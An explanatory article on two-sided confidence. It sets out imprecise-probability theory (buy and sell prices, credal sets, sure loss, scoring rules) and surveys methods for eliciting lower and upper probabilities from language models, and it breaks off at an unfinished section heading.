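# Eliciting two-sided confidence from language models as buy and sell prices

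## What are a buy price and a sell price for a claim?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. People who rely on its answers want to know how far to trust each one, and the usual measure is a single number. The model can write a probability next to its answer, or a researcher can compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, the word fragments it writes. But a single number doesn't show whether a model that puts 50% on a claim has good grounds for calling it a toss-up or knows nothing about it.

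Two-sided confidence is a proposal for telling these cases apart. The model gives two prices for a bet on the claim, the most it would pay to buy the bet and the least it would accept to sell it. A wide gap between the prices is supposed to mean that the model knows little. The idea comes from imprecise probability, a branch of probability theory that statisticians and philosophers developed for people and idealised agents. The theory is much better developed than the evidence. No study appears to have asked a language model for both prices of the same claim and then tested whether the gap is wider when the model knows less. The nearest evidence comes from models that state lower and upper probabilities, take one-sided bets, give numerical ranges or price ordinary goods.

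### De Finetti's single price

Take a ticket that pays $1 if a stated claim is true and nothing if it is false. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist of the twentieth century, proposed to read a person's probability for the claim off the price at which that person would trade the ticket. Someone who finds the claim 70% likely expects the ticket to return 70 cents on average, and so buys at any price below 0.70 and sells at any price above it. De Finetti called this number a prevision, or fair price. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities sets out, the method assumes an agent that neither seeks nor avoids risk and values every extra dollar equally. (A risk-averse agent would bid low and ask high even on a claim it understood perfectly.)

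An agent's fair prices have to obey the laws of probability, or the agent can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose the agent's fair price is $0.70 for a claim and $0.40 for its negation. A trader sells the agent both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the agent loses 10 cents whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the guaranteed loss is called a sure loss.

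De Finetti's argument also needs a more questionable premise, that an agent unwilling to buy at some price must be willing to sell at that price. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, object that an agent with little information may have no real preference between buying and selling. If the rules force it to choose, its choice is arbitrary and reveals nothing about its beliefs.

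The statistician C. A. B. Smith dropped the premise in 1961 and let the buying and selling prices differ. P. M. Williams also weakened it in a 1975 paper, published only in 2007, and Peter Walley developed these ideas into a full theory in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. De Finetti never adopted this approach. In *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) describe his remarks on the subject as few and mostly critical, though he knew the theory only before it was well developed. In *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning*, Zappia and co-authors find him somewhat more open to the idea, because he accepted that an interval of initial probabilities may sometimes be appropriate.

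### Walley's two prices

In Walley's theory, an agent gives two numbers for any gamble, meaning any payoff that depends on an uncertain fact. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2009) defines the lower prevision as the agent's supremum acceptable buying price and the upper prevision as the infimum acceptable selling price. The agent buys at any price below the first, sells at any price above the second, and may do neither at prices in between. For the $1 ticket, the two numbers are the claim's lower and upper probabilities, or in plain terms its buy price and sell price. When they are equal, their common value is de Finetti's fair price.

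An agent with a buy price of 0.35 and a sell price of 0.60 buys the ticket if someone offers it at 0.30 and sells if someone bids 0.70. At 0.50 it neither buys nor sells. Its spread, the sell price minus the buy price, is 0.25. Its midpoint is 0.475, but nothing in the theory makes that the agent's "real" probability.

A sell price is also a buy price in disguise. Compare what the agent gains or loses by selling the ticket on a claim at 0.60 with what it gains or loses by buying the ticket on the claim's negation at 0.40:

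| Trade | Claim true | Claim false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell the claim's ticket at 0.60 | 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Buy the negation's ticket at 0.40 | −0.40 | 1 − 0.40 = +0.60 |

The two trades are the same trade. The same arithmetic works for any price *q*: selling the claim at *q* has the payoffs of buying its negation at 1 − *q*. The lowest *q* at which the agent will sell therefore corresponds to the highest price it will pay for the negation, which gives the negation rule:

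sell price of a claim = 1 − buy price of its negation.

So two questions about buying are enough to recover both prices. The agent in the example pays up to 0.35 for the claim and up to 0.40 for its negation. These add up to 0.75, and the shortfall from 1, 0.25, is the spread. The philosopher Franz Huber, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), uses this shortfall to measure how far the evidence leaves a claim open. For an agent with a single fair price, the shortfall is always zero, even on a claim it has no evidence about.

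### Sure loss and credal sets

An agent's buy price should not be higher than its sell price. If an agent buys at 0.55 and sells at 0.45, a trader can sell the agent the ticket for 0.55, buy it back for 0.45 and keep 0.10. The trader makes this profit whether or not the claim is true, and can repeat the trade until the agent runs out of money.

The mistake is easy to spot with one claim, because the buy price exceeds the sell price, but it can be harder to see with several. Suppose an agent quotes a buy price of 0.60 and a sell price of 0.70 for "Smith wins the election", and 0.50 and 0.65 for "Jones wins the election". Each pair is fine by itself, but the agent will pay 1.10 for the two tickets together, and at most one of them can pay out.

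The general condition is that some probability distribution must give every claim a probability no lower than its buy price and no higher than its sell price. Here it would have to give Smith at least 0.60 and Jones at least 0.50, which is impossible because the two can't add up to more than 1. Finding such a distribution, or showing that none exists, is a linear programming problem, and *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) is about solving it efficiently. Researchers can run the same check on the prices that a language model states.

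The distributions that fit make up the agent's credal set. The agent buys a ticket when its expected value is above its price under every distribution in the set, and sells when it is below the price under every distribution. Otherwise, the agent doesn't trade. The buy price is therefore the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives the claim, and the sell price is the highest. An agent avoids sure loss exactly when its credal set contains at least one distribution.

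An agent can avoid sure loss and still refuse to pay more than 0.80 for a ticket on a claim it knows to be true. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that a buy price can avoid sure loss even when it is below the least that the gamble can pay. Walley's stronger requirement, coherence, rules this out. It requires each buy price to be at least as high as the agent's other buy prices imply. Suppose the agent would pay 0.30 for the ticket on Smith, 0.20 for the ticket on Jones, and only 0.40 for a ticket on "Smith or Jones". Nobody can make a certain profit from these prices. But the first two tickets together are worth exactly as much as the third, and the agent would pay 0.50 for the pair, so coherence requires it to pay at least 0.50 for the third.

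It is a theorem that an agent's buy prices are coherent if and only if they are the lowest values given by some credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. Coherence and avoiding sure loss are equivalent for single fair prices and differ only when there are separate buy and sell prices. More importantly for interpreting a spread, several credal sets can produce the same buy and sell prices, whereas a complete list of coherent fair prices determines a single probability distribution. For example, a committee whose members all give a claim a probability of either 0.35 or 0.60 quotes the same prices as a committee whose members' probabilities fill the whole range from 0.35 to 0.60.

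### Two coins

The case for two prices rests largely on examples like this one. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and have seen it land heads on about half of a hundred tosses. You have never seen a second coin tossed, and it may have any bias. Symmetry suggests a probability of 0.50 for heads in both cases, yet many people would rather bet on the first coin. Two prices can show this difference. For the fair coin, both prices are 0.50 and the spread is zero. For the unknown coin, the Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the agent pays nothing for the ticket and sells it only for the full dollar. An agent with a vague sense that most coins are roughly fair might instead buy at 0.30 and sell at 0.70. In *Possibilistic inferential models*, Martin (2025) treats complete ignorance in statistics the same way as the encyclopedia, giving the prior probability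 of any open hypothesis as "between 0 and 1".

The two coins illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much the agent knows. For example, the agent can't predict the fair coin's next toss by studying its past ones. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. The unknown coin involves both. If it lands heads in 620 of a thousand tosses, the agent's two prices should move toward 0.62 rather than 0 or 1, because the next toss is still a matter of chance. On this reading, the spread measures epistemic uncertainty, and the price at which the two meet shows how much aleatoric uncertainty is left.

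An urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous mixes the two kinds within a single draw. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent that knows only this would quote:

| The marble drawn is | Buy price | Sell price | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| not blue | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
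| blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The rows for "blue" and "not blue" follow the negation rule. The last row shows that an agent can be ignorant of the chances of blue and of yellow, yet know the chance of drawing one or the other. It would pay nothing for a ticket on blue and nothing for a ticket on yellow, but two thirds of a dollar for a ticket that wins on either. Many experimental subjects prefer to bet on red over blue, and also on "blue or yellow" over "not blue". No single probability distribution can justify both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. These people may be avoiding bets whose buy and sell prices differ.

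Walley tentatively suggested that the spread could measure how much evidence an agent has. This works for the coins and the urn but fails in other cases. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, the agent has more evidence than before it heard them, but still has good reason to keep its prices far apart. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described a related case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* retells. You know nothing about the players in one tennis match. In another, you have heard that one player is far better, but not which one. A wide spread on the player who serves first is appropriate in both matches, although you know much more about the second.

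New information can even widen a spread, an effect known as dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example. Someone takes a fair coin and writes a claim you know nothing about on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They then paint over the coin so you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your buy and sell prices for heads are both 0.50. The coin lands with the claim facing up, which means it landed heads only if the claim is true. A ticket on heads now pays exactly when the claim is true, and since you know nothing about the claim, your buy price falls to 0 and your sell price rises to 1.

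If an agent starts with prices of 0 and 1 for a hypothesis, the theory's standard rule for learning can leave them there permanently, because the committee includes members so certain that no evidence changes their minds. Walley answered that starting prices close to 0 and 1, but not equal to them, can still lead to reasonable prices. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that the problem does not arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs. New evidence normally narrows the spread, but the theory does not guarantee it.

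### Should a rational agent have two prices at all?

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that a rational agent's probability for a claim should be a single number rather than an interval. In its example, an agent's probability for rain is the interval from 10% to 80%. The agent is told about two bets in advance, then offered them in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not it rains.

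Bet B amounts to buying 25 tickets on rain at 0.40 each, and Bet A to selling 25 at 0.60 each. An agent with a buy price of 0.10 and a sell price of 0.80 has no reason to do either, so it may turn down both and miss out on a free $5. An agent with a single probability never turns down both, because it wants Bet B if its probability is above 0.40 and Bet A if it is below 0.60.

Elga considers several repairs and rejects them. One is for the agent to bet by the midpoint of its interval, so that a ticket paying $100 is worth exactly $45 to it. But if the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45. Another is for the agent to narrow its interval to between 60% and 80% when it turns down Bet A, so that it then accepts Bet B. The agent would then be changing its mind about the weather because it declined a bet. Elga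 also rejects rules that tie the second choice to the first through a plan, because the money at stake in Bet B is the same whether or not anyone offered Bet A.

The most effective reply defends a rule that Elga had wrongly dismissed: choose the option whose lowest expected payoff across the credal set is highest. For one-off offers, an agent following this rule behaves exactly like one with a buy price and a sell price. If the agent has accepted Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, because adding Bet B replaces a lowest expected payoff of −$5 with a certain $5. If it has turned down Bet A, it will turn down Bet B too, because Bet B alone has a lowest expected payoff of −$7.50. An agent that foresees these choices compares $5 with nothing and takes both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities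 should be sharp* that it escapes his criticism. One drawback is that an agent following the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

Others deny that the agent does anything wrong by refusing both bets. Isaac Levi had accepted that consequence decades earlier. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's principles of rationality are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without following them. Roberts argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (2013) that Elga's argument loses its force if imprecise belief is a case of vagueness. Given Elga's concession, his argument seems to count against some rules of choice but not against having two prices. It also matters less for measurement than for the theory of rationality, because a questioner who wants to know how much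 an agent knows can ask for both prices without offering it a sequence of bets.

Defenders of single probabilities can also represent ignorance by how easily a probability changes with new evidence. For example, an agent might initially consider every bias of the unknown coin equally likely. Its probability for heads is then 0.50, and one toss that lands heads raises it to 0.67. If the agent had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more would raise its probability only from 0.50 to about 0.505. This captures the difference between knowing and not knowing, but it requires asking the agent what it would believe after further evidence. It also gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin to one on the unknown coin.

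The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that buy and sell prices can reveal little about what an agent believes, because the agent may turn down every bet except at extremely favourable odds. He argues that a single price at which the agent must either buy or sell is more informative, because the agent cannot hold back. Mark Kaplan, however, objects to forced answers, because someone who names 0.8 when the rules require a number may have no reason for choosing 0.8. Both objections seem right. A forced single price can hide ignorance, and freely chosen buy and sell prices can be far apart because the agent is ignorant or merely because it is cautious.

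## How can a language model be asked for both prices?

A researcher can get a buy price and a sell price from a language model in several ways, which won't necessarily give the same numbers. The table lists the main methods, how many replies each needs per claim, and what researchers have tried so far.

| Procedure | Replies for one claim | Tried on language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for both prices | 1 or 2 | For goods, not for claims |
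| Ask for a buy price on the claim and another on its negation | 2 | With ordinary probabilities, not buy prices |
| Offer nine prices to buy at and nine to sell at | 18 | For claims, only buying or forced choices |
| Ask for a lower and an upper probability | 1 | Yes |
| Take the lowest and highest probability over five runs | 5 | Yes |

### Asking for both prices

The simplest method is to describe the ticket and ask the model for the highest price it would pay and the lowest price it would sell at. Asking these questions in separate conversations is probably better, because if the first price is in the context, the model may just add a margin to get the second. The prices for a single claim are easy to check, since both must lie between 0 and 1 and the buy price must not exceed the sell price.

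Researchers have asked models for buying and selling prices of goods. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a model gives its minimum selling price for an asset it owns, or its maximum buying price for the same asset, on an 11-point percentage scale. That scale would be too coarse for tickets, since a spread of 0.05 would appear as either 0 or 0.10. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), every tested model gave a lower selling price than buying price for consumer goods under neutral wording, a pattern that would guarantee a loss on a ticket.

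Models that trade on prediction markets come closer to pricing claims. The agent in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) trades on Kalshi, an exchange whose contracts pay $1 if an event happens. It can post limit orders, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a price it chooses, so a pair of orders can supply a buy price and a sell price. But these prices depend on what other traders are offering, because the agent is told to maximise profit and its instructions suggest placing orders inside the market's existing spread. Fees also push the prices apart. An immediate trade at 50 cents costs 1.75 cents, so an agent certain that a contract is worth 50 cents should buy only below about 48 cents and sell only above about 52.

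*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes training a model to quote an interval for each claim and using a linear program to check that the intervals avoid sure loss. Its experiments use only single probabilities, and it lists intervals among the open problems.

### Buying the claim and its negation

The negation rule lets a researcher get both prices without asking about selling. The researcher asks for the most the model would pay for a ticket on the claim and, in a separate conversation, for the most it would pay for a ticket on the negation. One minus the second price is the sell price. Because both questions are about buying, the spread can't come from the model treating buying and selling differently. It can still come from a habit of bidding low. If a model bids 0.05 too little on every ticket, its spread will be 0.10 too wide.

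Researchers who question models about claims and their negations usually count it as an error when the two probabilities don't sum to 1. Dragonevskiy, for instance, adds the probabilities that the model gives to an affirmative answer for the claim and for its negation, and measures half the absolute difference between the sum and 1. That measure is right for single probabilities, but if the two numbers are buy prices, a shortfall from 1 is the spread rather than an error. It would still be a mistake to read every shortfall in the existing data as a spread, because nobody asked those models what they would pay.

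The wording of the negation needs care. "Jones wins" is not the negation of "Smith wins" if a third candidate is running, and a model that misreads "it is not the case that" will give a meaningless second price. Reading answers off token probabilities can also cause errors. In Dragonevskiy's first run, a Cyrillic answer option collided with the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run. The filter for unusable replies missed the fault, and Dragonevskiy found it only by comparing prices for the same claim across question formats.

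### A ladder of offers

A model can also respond to offers instead of naming a price. The researcher offers the ticket at 0.10, 0.20 and so on up to 0.90, and the model buys or passes each time. The researcher then makes a second set of offers to buy the ticket from the model, which gives the sell price. Suppose the model buys at 0.30 but not at 0.40, and sells at 0.70 but not at 0.60. Its buy price is between 0.30 and 0.40 and its sell price is between 0.60 and 0.70, so its spread could be anything from 0.20 to 0.40.

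Consistent answers switch only once on each ladder. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They showed models a table of past cases and asked them to label a new case positive or negative, given a penalty for each kind of mistake. If the penalty is 30 for a false positive and 70 for a false negative, for example, a positive label is the better choice whenever its probability is above 30%. They asked about nine such thresholds in separate prompts. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 was consistent on every ladder. With reasoning turned off, it was consistent on 82% to 90% of them, depending on how many features the cases had. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning was consistent on 71% of ladders for the easiest cases and about 45% for the hardest.

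These ladders can't reveal a spread because the model has to choose one label or the other. A consistent ladder therefore has one switch point, which amounts to a forced single price. A model can show two prices only if it can decline offers both to buy and to sell.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes a prompt that covers only the buy side. A trading desk offers a contract on an event at a stated price, and the model answers BUY or PASS. But the model also states a probability in the same reply, which encourages it to compare that number with the price, so any spread between its buy and sell prices is likely to be small.

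In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offered models four bets on each case. The bets gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event occurred and lost one point otherwise. Risking one point to gain two is like paying $1 for a ticket that pays $3 if the event occurs, so the four bets correspond to prices of about 33, 20, 10 and 5 cents for a $1 ticket. The bets included no higher prices and no offers to sell, so they can locate a model's buy price only if it is low.

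*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) covers both buying and selling, with 24 rounds of each, but the goods are bundles of data. The model also plays different roles, as the head of procurement at an AI company when buying and a decision-maker at a hospital when selling, so any gap between its two prices could come from the change of role.

Two ladders of nine prices each take 18 replies per claim. A researcher can cut this to at most eight by always offering the price in the middle of the remaining range. But then no reply can contradict an earlier one, so the researcher can no longer check that the model's answers switch only once on each ladder.

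A model whose decisions don't depend on the price is a more serious problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports an experiment that gave open models a probability that their answer was correct and a threshold for giving it. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold the models in effect applied rose by only 0.07 to 0.31 in OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, and it fell in Tulu 3. On a two-sided ladder, a model that refuses every offer regardless of price would appear to have a buy price near 0 and a sell price near 1, just like a model with no information about the answer. Reasoning models seem less prone to this. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort reliably chose the action implied by its own stated probabilities when Sun and colleagues supplied them, and it did so 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning.

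A simpler kind of bet lets the model choose its stake. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), models bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency, at even odds, on whether another model would answer a question correctly. Bets of 40,000 or more were right about 99% of the time, and bets under 1,000 about 74%. But the stake is a single number, so a small one could mean either that the model has no idea or that it has good reason to think the chances are even.

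### Buy prices that sum to a dollar

*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to two-sided confidence. It presents four prompts, named DeFinetti, ProbInt, Credal and Pos. Each prompt comes with a question and a list of candidate answers. For an open-ended question, a model first writes the list. The list should contain every answer that could be correct on some reasonable reading of the question, without duplicates or explanations.

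DeFinetti is the only one of the four that mentions money. The model gives each answer a buy price between $0.00 and $1.00, described as the most it would pay for a bet on that answer. The bet pays $1.00 if the answer is correct, and otherwise the model loses what it paid. The instructions are to maximise expected profit, allowing for other reasonable readings of the question and for the possibility that several answers are equally correct. The prices must sum to exactly $1.00.

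A program then checks that no price is negative and that the sum is right. If either check fails, the program resends the same request until a set of prices passes. The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of attempts. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the prices, which is zero when one answer gets the whole dollar and highest when all answers get the same price.

DeFinetti yields one probability distribution and no spread, even though it is phrased in terms of bets. If the model pays $0.60 for one answer, it must pay $0.40 in total for all the others, and together those tickets are a bet against the first answer. By the negation rule, the model's sell price for the first answer is $1 minus $0.40, which is also $0.60. Yang and colleagues use DeFinetti to measure aleatoric uncertainty, chiefly whether a question has several right answers, and don't intend it to produce a spread.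 They use the other three prompts for epistemic uncertainty.

The fixed total doesn't suit ambiguous questions. If two answers are both certain to count as correct, each ticket is worth $1 and the pair is worth $2, but the rule forces the model to price them at something like $0.50 each. The resulting high entropy is useful for detecting ambiguity, but the prices are lower than a sensible bettor would pay.

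For questions with exactly one right answer, DeFinetti could test two-sided confidence by letting the prices sum to at most $1.00. The shortfall would show how much confidence the model left unassigned. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Asking again until the prices pass, and keeping only the replies that do, also makes the model look more coherent than it is. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's prices expose it to sure loss should keep the rejected replies too.

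### Lower and upper probabilities

ProbInt is two-sided, unlike DeFinetti, but without any mention of money. For each answer, the model gives a lower probability, defined as "the smallest probability you consider plausible", and an upper probability, "the largest probability you consider defensible". The lower probabilities must sum to at most 1.

In Walley's theory these two numbers are the buy price and the sell price, but a language model may not use them that way. It could give 0.20 as the smallest plausible probability for a claim and still offer to buy the ticket at 0.30, because it rates a probability as low as 0.20 as unlikely. Results from ProbInt are therefore evidence about stated intervals and may not hold for prices.

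The procedure uses the same loop as DeFinetti with a different check. A probability distribution can fit the intervals only if the lower probabilities sum to at most 1 and the upper probabilities sum to at least 1. (If the upper probabilities summed to 0.90, the model would in effect be selling a full set of tickets for 90 cents and paying out $1.) Yang and colleagues check only the lower sum because their score for a whole question uses only the lower probabilities.

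That reason doesn't apply to their score for a single answer, which is the upper probability minus the lower. Suppose the lower probabilities for three answers are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, and the model states an upper probability of 0.90 for the first. The other two answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30, so the first can't have more than 0.70. The stated interval passes the check even though it is 0.40 wide and the lower probabilities allow a width of at most 0.20.

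ProbInt needs only one reply if the first passes, and takes about as much compute as asking for a stated confidence. It had the best average rank at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in the comparison with single scores.

### From many intervals to one score

For one answer, the width of the interval is the obvious score. For a whole question, Yang and colleagues use a measure called maximum mean imprecision. It covers every group of answers, not just single ones. Each group *A* has a lower and an upper probability that the right answer is somewhere in it, and the score is the widest gap:

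maximum mean imprecision = the largest value of [upper(*A*) − lower(*A*)] over all groups *A*.

Groups matter because small gaps can add up. Suppose a question has ten answers, each with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. Each interval is 0.10 wide, but the chance that the right answer is among the first five could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, so the score is 0.50.

The number of groups doubles with each extra answer, so Yang and colleagues replace the exact score with an upper bound that is easier to compute:

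maximum mean imprecision ≤ 1 − the sum of the lower probabilities.

A full set of tickets pays exactly $1 when one answer is right, and the bound is $1 minus the total the model would pay for the tickets one at a time. With two answers, a claim and its negation, the negation rule makes the bound equal to the spread. With three or more, the bound can be higher than the spread.

In the example below, a model gives the same lower probabilities twice but different upper probabilities:

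| | Lower | Upper, wide case | Upper, narrow case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Answer C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exact score | | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bound | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With three answers, the exact score is the width of the widest single-answer interval, because a group of two answers is the negation of the third and so has the same width. Every interval is 0.2 wide in the wide case and 0.1 wide in the narrow case, so the exact score halves. The bound ignores sell prices, so it is 1 − (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2 in both cases.

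The bound is the exact score of a model that gave only its lower probabilities. Those already limit answer A's probability to 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is its upper probability in the wide case. The bound leaves out any further information in the upper probabilities. Good or bad results for ProbInt's question-level scores therefore reflect only how much probability the model's buy prices leave unassigned.

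This loss seems avoidable for short lists. A group's highest possible probability is either the sum of its answers' upper probabilities or 1 minus the sum of the other answers' lower probabilities, whichever is smaller. Its lowest possible probability is either the sum of its answers' lower probabilities or 1 minus the sum of the other answers' upper probabilities, whichever is larger. Ten answers make 1,024 groups, which a computer can check almost instantly.

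### Possibility scores

With Pos, the model rates how plausible each answer is, from 0.0 for impossible to 1.0 for fully plausible. It then rates how plausible it is that some answer missing from the list is correct. The scores don't have to sum to anything, so several answers can be fully plausible at once. This helps with open-ended questions, where the list may be incomplete, because the model can score "something else" highly without lowering the other scores.

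The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the program only divides each one by the largest. Maximum mean imprecision, the uncertainty score, is then the second-largest of the rescaled scores. For example, ratings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for three answers and 0.2 for anything else become 1, 0.75, 0.125 and 0.25, so the uncertainty score is 0.75. To score a single answer, the model rates the answer and its negation, and the program divides the smaller rating by the larger.

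Possibility scores can be read as sell prices. In the example, the leading answer has a sell price of $1. Its negation has a sell price of $0.75, so the leading answer's buy price is $0.25 and its spread is $0.75. Every other answer has a buy price of zero.

This makes Pos a poor fit for some simple cases. A model told that a coin is fair should rate both heads and tails as fully plausible, which gives an uncertainty score of 1. A model with no information about the coin gets the same score. The main reason to ask for two prices is to tell these cases apart. Yang and colleagues found that Pos was more sensitive than ProbInt or Credal to random noise in a task, as expected of a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

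### Several runs or several models

Credal builds an interval from several single probabilities instead of asking a model for the interval directly. The researcher asks for the probability of each answer several times, using different random seeds or different models, and takes the lowest and highest replies as the lower and upper probabilities. If five runs give an answer probabilities of 0.70, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.65, its interval runs from 0.55 to 0.80.

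Under the prompt's wording, the model estimates how likely it is that each answer "would be given as a response to the question", which is not quite the probability that the answer is correct. The instructions do add that correct answers should generally get higher values, and that different readings of the question can affect those values. The probabilities must not sum to more than 1. Yang and colleagues used five runs of one model for their question-answering tests. In another experiment they combined GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini wrote a single list of answers so that all three models assigned probabilities to the same options. The repeated requests make Credal more expensive than ProbInt or Pos.

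Credal infers uncertainty from disagreement between runs, but the runs can agree even when the model lacks evidence. If all five runs give 0.50 for a coin that nobody has ever tossed, the spread is zero, just as it is for a coin known to be fair. The interval also depends on the number of runs, since a sixth run can widen it but never narrow it.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compute probability intervals from a committee of fine-tuned models without asking them to state any probabilities. They keep one model's weights fixed and train several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on resampled versions of the same data with different training settings. With each adapter, the model assigns a probability to a possible answer, and the smallest and largest of these become the lower and upper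 probabilities.

The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. An answer with an interval from 0.55 to 0.75 beats one with an interval from 0.15 to 0.30. If the intervals were 0.40 to 0.70 and 0.25 to 0.45, the system would return both answers. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. When Manchingal and colleagues corrupted the accompanying text, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%.

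This method doesn't depend on whether a model understands a question about prices or answers it sincerely. But it requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most of the strongest models, and the width of the intervals depends partly on how different the researchers choose to make the adapters.

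## Can a payment or scoring rule make the two prices truthful?

Asking a model for two prices doesn't give it a reason to state them honestly. Economists and statisticians often pay people to report their beliefs, under rules that give honest answers the highest expected payment. These rules work well for a single probability but need extra assumptions for two prices, and it isn't obvious what would count as paying a language model.

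The most obvious incentive is to make the agent trade at the prices it quotes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that this can fail if the other trader already knows whether the claim is true. That trader buys tickets that will pay and sells tickets that won't, so the agent can rule out a loss only by quoting a buy price of 0 and a sell price of 1, whatever it believes.

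### Scoring one probability

De Finetti avoided this problem by scoring forecasts instead of trading on them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If an agent's probability is *p* and it states *q*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The agent controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. An agent that believes a claim is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.25 if it reports either 50% or 90%. The rule is therefore *strictly proper*, meaning that the honest report is always the unique best one.

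### Scoring two prices

One way to score an agent with a buy price of 0.50 and a sell price of 0.70 is to add the Brier penalties of the two prices. Another is to penalise only the price at which a trade would lose money, which is the sell price if the claim is true and the buy price if it is false.

| Prices quoted | Both penalised: true | Both penalised: false | One penalised: true | One penalised: false |
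| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

When both prices count, the agent does better by quoting its midpoint for both, whether or not the claim is true, which removes the spread. When only one counts, it does better by quoting 0 and 1, which makes the spread as wide as possible.

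No scoring rule can always make the honest interval the unique best report if the score is a single real number that changes continuously with the reported interval. This theorem appears in the 2012 version of *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, whose 2011 version generalised the Brier score to separate lower and upper forecasts. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosopher Jim Joyce must give up either his view that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy or his view that they can be imprecise.

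A related result is that if honesty must do at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the agent's credal set, the rule must give the same penalties to all intervals that leave both outcomes possible. A completely ignorant agent's set includes certainty that the claim is true and certainty that it is false. Its honest report of 0 and 1 must therefore get a penalty at least as low as any other report's, whether the claim is true or false. An agent whose honest prices are 0.50 and 0.70 could then quote 0 and 1 without ever doing worse. Honesty can match that only if the two reports get the same penalty in both cases. The same argument applies to every other interval that leaves both outcomes possible, so the rule can't reward an agent for reporting one of these intervals rather than another.

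Schervish and colleagues suggest instead asking the agent for every forecast it considers acceptable under an ordinary strictly proper score for a single forecast. The list depends on the agent's decision rule. Suppose its credal set contains only the probabilities 0.35 and 0.60. If it accepts any forecast that is best under some distribution in the set, it lists exactly those two. If it rejects a forecast only when another is better under every distribution, it lists everything from 0.35 to 0.60. If it minimises its worst expected Brier penalty, it lists only 0.50, which doesn't reveal its ignorance. The score also applies to each forecast separately, so it doesn't reward the agent for giving a complete list.

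### Announcing how the prices will be used

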